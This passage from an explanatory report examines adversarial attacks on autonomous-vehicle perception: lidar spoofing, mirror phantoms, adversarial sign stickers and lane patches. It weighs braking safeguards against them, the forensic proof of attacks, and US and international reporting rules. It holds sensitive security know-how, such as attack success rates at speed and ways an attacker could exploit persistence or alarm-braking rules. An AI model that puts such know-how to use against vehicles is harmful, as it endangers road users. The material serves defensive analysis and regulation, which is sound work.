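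A car that follows the rule will brake for almost anything that might be real, which is what some attackers want. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports trials in which mirrors made a real car's lidar register phantom objects while the car drove itself with a safety driver on board. In every successful attack, the planning software treated the phantom as a real threat and stopped the car. In one set-up, the phantom appeared only when the car was within a few metres, so the car braked abruptly. In another, the software labelled the object "unknown", but the car still made a full emergency stop. Both stops were reasonable given the information the software had.

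### The cost of waiting

The car could wait a few more frames for confirmation before it brakes. Suppose an object is 12 metres ahead and the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 1.2 seconds. If the car waits 0.3 seconds, 9 metres and 0.9 seconds remain. The last column of the table shows how hard the car must then brake to avoid contact, assuming the object's speed stays constant and the brakes act at once.

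| Wait | Gap left | Time to collision | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 m | 1.2 s | 4.2 m/s² |
| 0.3 s | 9 m | 0.9 s | 5.6 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 7 m | 0.7 s | 7.1 m/s² |
| 0.8 s | 4 m | 0.4 s | 12.5 m/s² |

The car can wait 0.3 seconds and still stop in time, but after 0.8 seconds it would need to brake harder than it can on a dry road. Waiting makes sense only while the car can still stop, and only if the extra frames could change the decision. If the object has an even chance of being real and the threshold for braking is 1%, those frames would have to be at least 99 times as likely from a phantom as from a real object to change the decision.

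Gentle braking during the wait recovers some of the lost margin. If the car brakes at 2 metres per second squared for those 0.3 seconds, it then needs 4.9 metres per second squared to avoid contact, rather than 5.6. If the object turns out to be a phantom, the car has lost only about 2 km/h. Because needless gentle braking does so little harm, it is justified at a much lower probability than an emergency stop. If that harm is 0.1 on the same scale and gentle braking keeps a later stop possible, the threshold falls to about 0.1%.

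### What brief errors do to emergency braking

In the preprint *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) simulated two common safety functions. Automatic emergency braking brakes hard when the time to collision falls below 1.2 seconds, and adaptive cruise control keeps the car at least 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. The researchers altered the detected objects directly to imitate errors that earlier work had linked to lidar attacks, and did not reproduce any physical attack.

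They first ran six driving scenarios 120 times each without adding any errors. In these 720 runs, emergency braking came on in 6.1%, always for a real hazard. When they added a phantom object to the motorway scenario, emergency braking came on in 41.8% of runs, and in 72.6% of those cases the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds.

Such a short error does so much harm because the controller, once it detects a hazard, keeps braking even after the hazard disappears from the detections. If it released the brakes as soon as the phantom vanished, 0.3 seconds of braking at 6 metres per second squared would slow the car by only 1.8 metres per second. But releasing them that soon would be dangerous when the detector briefly misses a real vehicle.

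Losing track of a real vehicle was the worst failure in the simulations. When the vehicle ahead vanished from the detections for more than 0.4 seconds on the motorway, the car hit it in 27.3% of runs. The controller treated the reappearing vehicle as a new object and restarted its assessment, so it braked an average of 0.6 seconds late. The car also braked half a second late when a constant error made the vehicle ahead appear 20% farther away than it was.

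During real cut-ins, the main problem was flickering, where detections came and went from one frame to the next. With flickering, the car switched repeatedly between braking and accelerating in 61.2% of cut-in runs, compared with 52.4% across all scenarios. The switching often began just after the relative speed changed sharply. A likely reason is that a cut-in brings the car close to its braking threshold, so each lost or recovered detection turns the brakes off or on. Spray or a partly hidden van could cause the same flicker without an attacker.

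Some of the baseline figures are inconsistent. Emergency braking should come on only when the time to collision falls below 1.2 seconds, but the shortest time in any baseline run was 1.6 seconds. The paper also gives the hardest baseline braking as 6.0 m/s², but reports that 4.8% of baseline cases exceeded 6.5 m/s². The study is therefore better evidence of how these controllers fail than of how often they fail.

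### Three safeguards and what they cost

Ganiuly and colleagues then added three safeguards that change only how the car responds. None of them tries to detect an attack.

| Safeguard | Reported gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence: an obstacle must appear in three consecutive frames before emergency braking starts | 63.7% fewer false emergency stops | Later braking for real obstacles (not reported) |
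| Smoother braking: the braking command can change only gradually | No more switching between braking and accelerating in 78.5% of affected runs | Slower build-up of braking in a real emergency (not reported) |
| Gradual slowing: the car slows down when detections become unstable | Collisions after losing the leader fell from 27.3% to 9.4% of motorway runs | 6.8% longer travel time |
| All three together | 68.9% fewer collisions and 54.1% fewer false emergency stops | Not reported separately |

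The two unreported effects on stopping distance could be large. At ten frames a second, the third frame arrives 0.2 seconds after the first, and in that time the car covers 2 metres of the 12-metre gap in the example above. If the smoothing also limits the increase in braking to 10 metres per second squared each second, the car needs 0.6 seconds to reach 6 metres per second squared, which adds about as much distance as waiting another 0.3 seconds. Together, the two safeguards would turn a comfortable stop into a marginal one.

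The combination prevented fewer false stops than persistence did alone. The paper doesn't explain this, and the two figures may cover different sets of runs. One safeguard may also partly undo another, so designers can't add up the separate gains.

Persistence is also easier to beat than you would expect from the 63.7% figure. It mainly removes short phantoms, which caused most of the false stops in this simulation. An attacker who can keep a phantom in place for three frames still triggers the emergency stop, slightly later.

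### Holding on to the last reading

A vehicle that was 30 metres ahead can't have vanished 0.4 seconds later. When the car loses track of the vehicle ahead, it could therefore keep that vehicle's last known position for a moment, while accepting a new obstacle at once. Berdich and Groza tested a check like this in *Cyberattacks on Adaptive Cruise Controls and Emergency Braking Systems*. Their software keeps the old value when the measured gap suddenly grows, but accepts the new value when the gap suddenly shrinks, because there may be a real obstacle.

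In a simulation, an attacker sent random false values over the car's internal network, and some got past its intrusion detector. Without the check, the car using cruise control crashed when 20% of the gap values were false. With the check, it avoided a crash even when half were false. The check helped less with emergency braking, which was tested with a child running out from between parked cars. It prevented the collision when 10% of the gap values were false, but when half were false it reduced the impact speed only from 45.6 to 44.3 km/h.

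The asymmetry works well for a real cut-in, because the car responds immediately when the gap shrinks. But the check lets through a false report of a shrinking gap just as easily, so it gives no protection against phantom braking. It also may not stop a steady false report of a clear road for long. Berdich and Groza expect a badly chosen threshold to delay a true value by only a tenth of a second, and a constant false value would probably get through after the same delay.

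They conclude that a detector that catches 97.5% of random false values would be acceptable. That is an extrapolation, because the best detector they simulated caught 95%. At that rate, false braking commands led the car to hit the child at 30 km/h, but adding a check on sudden changes prevented this collision too.

### Full braking at every alarm

Reusing old readings becomes risky when false values keep coming. Ben Othmane, Konapalli and Mareedu (2026), in *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems*, reject reuse for this reason and propose braking as soon as the intrusion detector raises an alarm. They consider an attack that falsifies the car's own speed reading, which makes the cruise control accelerate when it shouldn't. They prove that, under certain conditions, braking at the alarm prevents a collision with the car ahead.

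The proof starts from a safe following distance:

$$d_{\text{safe}} = hv + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $a$ is its braking rate, and $h$ is a reaction time, typically 1.5 to 2.5 seconds. The argument then has four steps:

1. When the attack begins, the gap to the leader is larger than $d_{\text{safe}}$.
2. The detector raises the alarm within $h$ seconds. In that time the car covers at most $hv$ metres.
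3. At least $v^2/2a$ metres of the gap therefore remain, even if the leader has barely moved.
4. This is exactly the distance the car needs to stop at braking rate $a$, so it can't reach the leader.

The proof is simple, but it holds only under certain conditions. The detector must make no mistakes, respond faster than the reaction time, and keep the alarm on once it raises one. The car must also not speed up between the start of the attack and the alarm. This last condition is a problem because the attack works by making the car speed up.

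The condition in step 1 is hard to meet on a busy motorway. At 30 metres per second, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 3.4 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 177 metres. A van that cuts in 20 metres ahead breaks the condition. The proof then no longer guarantees safety, although the car may well be safe because the van is moving too.

Ben Othmane and colleagues acknowledge that perfect detection is unrealistic and cite typical accuracies of 97% to 99%. In their simulations, cars went much longer without crashing once accuracy exceeded about 95%, although the plot shows a single run for each setting. These results give little information about false alarms, which matter more here because the alarm never switches off. At the 36 false alarms an hour worked out earlier, the car would drive for an average of 100 seconds before a false alarm made it brake to a halt.

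The model contains only the car and the vehicle ahead of it, so it cannot represent the car being hit from behind, as the Zoox test cars were. Emergency braking at every alarm makes most sense for an attack like the one in this paper, where the car no longer has a trustworthy speed reading and continuing to drive is clearly dangerous, but it is a poor response to doubt about a van in the next lane.

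### Slowing down without knowing the cause

A gentler design responds to low confidence instead of an alarm. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses openpilot, which gives a confidence score for each lane line it detects. An adversarial patch that looked like dirt on the road could steer the car out of its lane within a second. As the car approached the patch, the confidence score dropped sharply.

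When confidence falls below a threshold, their version of the software assumes either an attack or heavy interference from the surroundings, and it responds to both in the same way:

1. It estimates how uncertain each point of the lane lines is, partly by running the detection network 20 times with random parts switched off.
2. It uses the most confident lane detection from the last 0.35 seconds.
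3. It plans a path that allows for the uncertainty in the lane lines.
4. It slows the car, but not below a set minimum speed.

In simulation at 20 metres per second, the original software drifted 0.8 to 1.2 metres sideways, enough to leave the lane. The modified version drifted 0.1 to 0.4 metres, which is 55% to 91% less, depending on the patch. Both versions kept to the centre of the lane when there was no attack.

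The main advantage of this design is that it doesn't need to distinguish a patch from a real stain. But it depends on the confidence score, and an attacker could look for a patch that misleads the software without lowering its confidence. Jiao and colleagues also don't report how often worn markings, rain or low sun would slow the car. These conditions are common, so a low threshold would affect traffic as well as security.

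### Shared control and human takeover

A car can also blend a cautious action with its normal one and let a person overrule both. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, call their version RAIL. It combines three warning signs into one risk score:

$$\text{risk} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{3}(1 - w_i r_i)$$

Each $r_i$ is the strength of a sign, from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ is its weight. A mismatch between planned and actual steering has a weight of 0.3, a short time to collision 0.4, and unusual lidar readings 0.3. If all three signs have a strength of 0.5, the risk is 0.42, which exceeds the threshold of 0.3. The car then mixes in a safer action, such as extra braking or a lower speed limit, and the share of the safer action grows with the risk. A real cut-in also raises the risk by shortening the time to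 collision, which is desirable because the car should be cautious then too.

In simulation, the researchers spoofed the lidar in bursts of 5 seconds to make an obstacle seem to appear 4 metres ahead. RAIL reached its destination without crashing or leaving the road in 80% of attacked runs, and a person took over in 3%. The attack succeeded, causing a crash or a departure from the road, in 11%. The best comparison system reached its destination safely in 77% of runs, a person took over in 17%, and the attack succeeded in 20%. Attacks that altered the car's steering and speed commands were harder to contain, and a person had to take over from RAIL in 37% of those runs.

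These results overstate how well the response to phantoms works, because an attack counted as successful only if the car crashed or left the road within 3 seconds of a burst. A phantom that only made the car brake hard counted as a failed attack, even though that may be all the attacker wanted. RAIL also averaged only about 23 km/h in normal driving. Wasif and colleagues leave a fuller study of the human operator to future work.

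On a motorway, a person would often be too slow to take control. The safe-distance formula allows 1.5 to 2.5 seconds for a human driver to start braking, which is longer than the 1.2 seconds available in the earlier example. A passenger in a driverless taxi may not be able to take control at all.

People may also misjudge what is happening. Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023), in *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, surveyed 100 US car owners online. In still images, participants could tell an altered stop sign from a normal one, and a road with a dirt-like patch from a clean road. Each then watched one of two 11-second videos of simulated attacks. On average, they did not believe either video showed a deliberate attack.

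Of the 43 people who watched the video of the patch steering a car into an oncoming lorry, 28 blamed an error or confusion in the car's software, and several thought the patch was ice. In the other video, the car overshot a stop sign, but most of the 57 viewers thought it had stopped. Twenty-five of them gave answers suggesting they didn't understand why a driver would need to take over.

A driver doesn't need to recognise an attack to take over, and participants said they would want to in both situations. More seriously, many didn't notice the missed stop, so they wouldn't have known to correct it. Thirty-four of the 43 who watched the collision wanted an alert, but only 11 asked for an instruction to take over. The car can only alert the driver if it detects a problem, which it didn't in the stop-sign attack. The survey used short videos rather than a driving simulator, so it can't show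 how quickly anyone would have reacted.

### Can an attacker exploit the response?

An attacker who knows how a car responds to a suspected attack can try to trigger that response. If every alarm causes full braking, the attacker doesn't need to fake a convincing vehicle. A crude false signal that the detector catches easily will stop the car, and a better detector would make this attack more reliable. Ben Othmane and colleagues assume that an alarm, once raised, never clears, so with this braking rule one brief intrusion would leave the car stationary in its lane. They don't test attacks that set off the alarm on purpose.

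Ignoring suspicious objects is worse. The attacker then only has to make a real object look fake, for example by adding a false lidar point to a pedestrian's shadow, and the car may drive into it. The decision rule limits this danger by letting the car disregard an object only when it is very unlikely to be real.

An attacker can exploit even the persistence safeguard. If emergency braking requires three consecutive detections, a real vehicle detected only in every other frame will never trigger it. Ganiuly and colleagues simulated both this kind of flicker and the persistence rule, but they don't report whether the combination ever stopped the car from braking for a real obstacle. Requiring three detections in any five frames would fix the problem, but a flickering phantom could then trigger braking too.

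Slowing gradually gives an attacker the least to gain. Someone who keeps lowering the car's confidence can still delay it or hold up the traffic behind, which may make the attack worthwhile at a busy junction. But a car that loses a few kilometres per hour is much less likely to cause a crash than one that stops suddenly or drives on regardless. Designers can limit the harm further by having the car gradually return to normal driving once its readings agree again, so that brief interference doesn't cause several minutes of slow driving. The car would still need to be able to brake hard, because a van 12 metres ahead may be real. An attacker who can create a convincing phantom at that distance will therefore still cause an emergency stop.

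## What do incidents on public roads show, and can an attack be proved afterwards?

A driver whose car brakes for no visible reason can rarely tell whether a shadow, a software error or an attacker was the cause. In February 2022 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, began investigating sudden slowdowns in Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars using adaptive cruise control or Tesla's more advanced driving software. The investigation covered about 695,000 cars. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the summary NHTSA issued when it closed the case in June 2026, reports about 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates, none of which led to a crash or an injury.

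Typically, the car lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds on a fast road, and the driver saw no vehicle ahead in the lane. Losing 15 miles per hour in two seconds means braking at about 3.4 metres per second squared, slightly more than the threshold for "hard braking" in the tests of the painted van. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

Most of the slowdowns probably had an innocent cause, although a phantom object could have produced the same reports. Many happened in sunshine on roads with shadows. Some of Tesla's data also fitted the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022, and incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The fall may overstate the improvement, because NHTSA found that complaints rose when the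 problem was in the news.

The summary contains evidence about the slowdowns only as a group, with no cause for any single one and no discussion of deliberate interference. If ten of the 25,900 slowdowns had been attacks, the totals would look the same. NHTSA closed the case because it saw little danger to drivers, but said that closing it was not a finding that the cars had no defect.

People have also stopped driverless cars on purpose without falsifying any sensor readings. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Such interference is fairly easy to prove, because cameras can film the cone and the person who puts it there. An attack that falsifies a sensor reading may leave much less visible evidence.

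For that reason, a public record with no confirmed attack of this kind would be weak evidence that none had happened. If investigators recognised one attack in 100, to use an invented figure, there would still be about a 5% chance that they had recognised none after 300 attacks. Cars can also fail to detect that their sensors are impaired. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns an alleged failure of Tesla's driving software to detect that its view had deteriorated and to warn the driver. A car with that weakness might record nothing unusual, whether fog or an attacker had impaired its view.

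### Attacks on cars that people can buy

Tests on commercial cars give a better idea of what an attacker could do. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using altered speed-limit signs in real driving conditions. Success against one system does not show how many others share the weakness.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from leading brands in the US. They reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to make a car miss a stop sign or a 25 mph sign. Because carmakers keep their software secret, they designed the stickers using two publicly available object detectors. One car recognised both kinds of sign and the other three recognised one each, giving 30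 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector.

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations failed in all three runs. The other two worked every time, and both hid a stop sign from the same car model. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for attacks on unfamiliar software. One of the three attacks had worked on an unnamed commercial car in its original paper, but it worked on none of these four cars.

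Wang and colleagues think one reason may be how the cars store signs in memory. They showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds and then hid it. Three of the four car models still kept the sign in memory a minute later and cleared it only after driving past its position.

This memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign. A sticker with a 90% chance of hiding the sign each time has only a 35% chance of hiding it all ten times. A false sign has to succeed only once, so one with a 10% chance of being accepted each time has a 65% chance of getting into the car's memory. The researchers recalculated the success rates of some earlier hiding attacks, which fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less.

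However, memory can't explain the whole pattern, because the one car without it resisted every attack, and the car on which two attacks succeeded could remember stop signs. The difference between the researchers' object detectors and the carmakers' own software probably matters too. The tests took place on a rooftop car park at 5 miles per hour in sunshine. The researchers judged success by whether the car displayed the sign and did not measure any effect on its driving.

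In lidar attacks, the obstacle was keeping a laser on a small moving target. Earlier tests had reached at most 5 km/h. In February 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues presented *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* at a security conference. They reported attacks on a lidar on a car travelling at up to 60 km/h, using roadside equipment that could aim at the car from 110 metres away. At 60 km/h, the equipment hid a pedestrian from the lidar's detection software at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres from the pedestrian, roughly the braking distance at that speed.

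A modified attack worked against a newer lidar that checks whether returning pulses are its own. At 60 km/h and more than 40 metres from the pedestrian, it succeeded every time. Between 20 and 30 metres, it succeeded 50% of the time, but the detection software missed the pedestrian 51% of the time at that distance without any attack, so the test shows no effect of the attack there.

The researchers also made an older type of lidar detect a phantom wall. The wall averaged about 1,000 false points at 20 to 30 metres from the car and 410 within 10 metres. The shadow check described earlier assumed an attacker could add at most 200. The lidars differ, so the comparison is rough, but that limit now looks too low. Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, which prevents attackers from adding objects this way, though the researchers could still make real objects disappear.

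No driving software controlled the car in the high-speed tests, so Sato and colleagues tested how such software would respond using a development vehicle running Autoware. The vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into it at up to 5 km/h during the attack. In another test, it stopped from 15 km/h for a phantom wall and stayed there as long as the attack continued.

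The researchers consider similar outcomes very likely at higher speeds. This is plausible for a vehicle that relies on one lidar to detect obstacles, but less certain for a commercial robotaxi with several kinds of sensor. The researchers acknowledge that robotaxis may have their own countermeasures.

### Evidence of a false reading and a deliberate cause

To prove an attack of this kind afterwards, investigators have to show that the car's reading was false and that somebody caused the error on purpose. The table lists what they could learn from different records if a car had braked for a van that appeared to drift into its lane.

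| Evidence | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Raw camera images and lidar points | Whether the van left its lane | Why the software misplaced it |
| Logged boxes, tracks and forecasts | The stage at which the error first appeared | Whether anyone provoked the error |
| The van, or clear images of its paintwork | Whether a pattern caused the error | Whether anyone designed the pattern for that purpose |
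| Logs of software changes and network traffic | Whether an intruder altered data inside the car | Whether someone attacked from outside |
| Similar events at the same place | Whether the cause is local | Whether the cause is deliberate |

Raw sensor data matter most when an attack hides real objects. If a car stores only its list of detected objects, a hidden pedestrian and an empty road look identical afterwards. The newer attack by Sato and colleagues removed at least 96% of the lidar points in an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high, so the raw scan should contain a hole that includes the surroundings as well as the hidden object. Dirt on the sensor could also make a hole, but it would stay in the same direction relative to the car, whereas a hole from a roadside attack should shift as the car approaches.

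Logs of the intermediate stages also need timestamps. In the sign tests, a car that detected a sign for one second kept it in memory for at least a minute. An investigator with only that stored record couldn't tell whether the sign had stood there all day or someone had held it up briefly.

Investigators could recreate the error with the painted van if they had the raw images and the exact software version. They would run the software on the original images, then remove the pattern digitally and run it again. If the false drift disappeared, the pattern had caused it. An ordinary advertisement might have the same effect by chance, so they should also test many ordinary designs. If none of those shifted the van's box by half a metre, but this pattern pushed it steadily towards the car's path, the pattern would be much more likely to be deliberate than accidental.

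An attack may leave few physical traces. The lasers in the lidar tests were infrared, so a witness would not see them. The mirrors in *Seeing is Deceiving* need no electronics and can hide real objects or create phantom ones. A mirror might appear in the car's camera footage, but shop windows and polished lorries also reflect laser light, so investigators would still need evidence of who put the mirror there and why.

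Repeated events can rule out coincidence. Suppose cars brake needlessly once in every 10,000 passes along an ordinary stretch of road, but three of 50 cars do so at one spot within an hour. If the events were independent, the probability of exactly three would be about 2 in 100 million. A company that monitored a million combinations of spot and hour would expect 0.02 such clusters by chance.

But a bridge's shadow could affect all three cars. If the braking returns at the same time on every sunny day, a shadow is the more likely explanation. A cluster that appears only once, under a cloudy sky, is more suspicious, though temporary roadworks or a parked lorry could cause it. The comparison requires data from many cars, so a private owner could not make it alone.

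### Do different attacks leave different signatures?

Measurements of the car's behaviour might narrow down the cause of an incident. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) report that different classes of attack produce distinct patterns in steering, processing time and the number of images handled per second. They tested small research vehicles that follow a track using one camera. They ran each attack ten times, and each run had 5 seconds of normal driving and 8 seconds of attack.

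The table gives averages for some of the attacks. Steering deviation is the difference from the average steering value in normal driving, measured on the vehicle's own scale.

| Condition | Steering deviation | Processing time | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.02 | – | – |
| An intruder changes the steering output | 0.72 | +2% | −0.3% |
| Software on the vehicle repeatedly recalculates changes to the image | 0.42 | +3,360% | −69% |
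| Software discards camera images | 0.08 | +25% | −75% |
| A projector adds false lane lines to the track | 0.27 | −6.5% | +4% |

The differences are large, but some result from how the researchers ran the attacks. Processing time rose so much because the vehicle's own processor calculated the image changes during the drive. An attacker who paints a van does that calculation beforehand, which adds no load to the victim's computer.

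The projected lane lines are closer to the problem on public roads. They change the steering without adding processing time, because the software handles them like real lines. A strip of tar or an old lane marking could mislead it in the same way and would probably produce the same measurements.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the attacks only with normal driving on a clean track, under artificial light that varied by no more than 5%. The study therefore provides no evidence that the signatures separate attacks from unusual but genuine scenes. An ordinary fault could also be mistaken for an attack on the computer, since an overheating processor may handle fewer images per second.

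The paper compares averages and does not test how often a program could identify an attack from a single run. For the changed steering output, the standard deviation was 0.71, almost as large as the average. The measurements could still help investigators look for an intruder inside the car's software, but normal processing times wouldn't rule out an attack through the scene.

### Which duties depend on the cause?

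International standards divide the problem by cause. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as an object detector mistaking a shadow for a vehicle, and leaves attacks to other standards. ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers cybersecurity risk management from a vehicle's design to the end of its life.

The error caused by the painted van is a weakness of perception under ISO 21448 if the paint is an ordinary advertisement, but it looks like a security problem if somebody designed the paint to cause the error. The software has the same weakness in both cases and may need the same repair. A driver who cuts in to provoke braking doesn't exploit the car's electronics, so a cybersecurity process could easily miss the manoeuvre.

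In countries that apply UN Regulation No. 155, which do not include the United States, manufacturers need an approved system for managing cybersecurity before they can get approval for a vehicle type. They must monitor for attacks and report the results to the approval authority at least once a year. Vehicles must also provide data for analysing attempted or successful attacks. A manufacturer that mistakes an attack for an ordinary perception error may therefore leave it out of its report, and may not keep the data needed to correct the mistake.

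NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the main US reporting rule for automated vehicles, avoids this difficulty because the companies it names have to report certain crashes whatever the cause. It has been in force since June 2025 and applies if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user. For self-driving cars, they also have five days to report a crash after which a vehicle needs towing, and they report less serious crashes monthly.

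Even an unverified claim triggers the duty to report, so a company can't wait until it has worked out what happened. Under the order, a car also counts as involved if its braking contributed to another vehicle's crash. If a robotaxi stops for a phantom object and the driver behind swerves into a barrier, the robotaxi's operator may have to report the crash even though nothing touched the robotaxi.

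Many attacks would still leave no report. If the robotaxi stops for the phantom and nobody hits anything, there is no crash to report. If the car behind bumps into it, injuring no one and causing less than $1,000 of damage, the operator usually doesn't have to report it, because for damage that small the order covers only crashes in which the self-driving car struck something or was the only vehicle involved.

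In its May 2026 notice *Agency Information Collection Activities*, NHTSA kept these rules, and it plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. It declined to require reports of near misses because they would increase the burden on companies. That limit makes sense for a system meant to find defects through crashes, but it leaves out the harmless stops that could reveal an attacker testing a method or returning to the same junction.

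The cause of a crash matters again when a company has to decide whether its car has a safety defect, which a separate law requires it to report. A company that blames an attacker may conclude that the car has no defect, even if the attack exploited a weakness that ordinary traffic could also expose. Outsiders may not be able to check that conclusion from crash reports, because a suspected attack would probably appear in the written account of the crash, and NHTSA allows companies to request confidentiality for parts of that account.

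Companies have also made mistakes with the much simpler task of telling driver-assistance software from a self-driving system. NHTSA says some earlier crash reports listed one as the other, and it is working with the companies to correct them.
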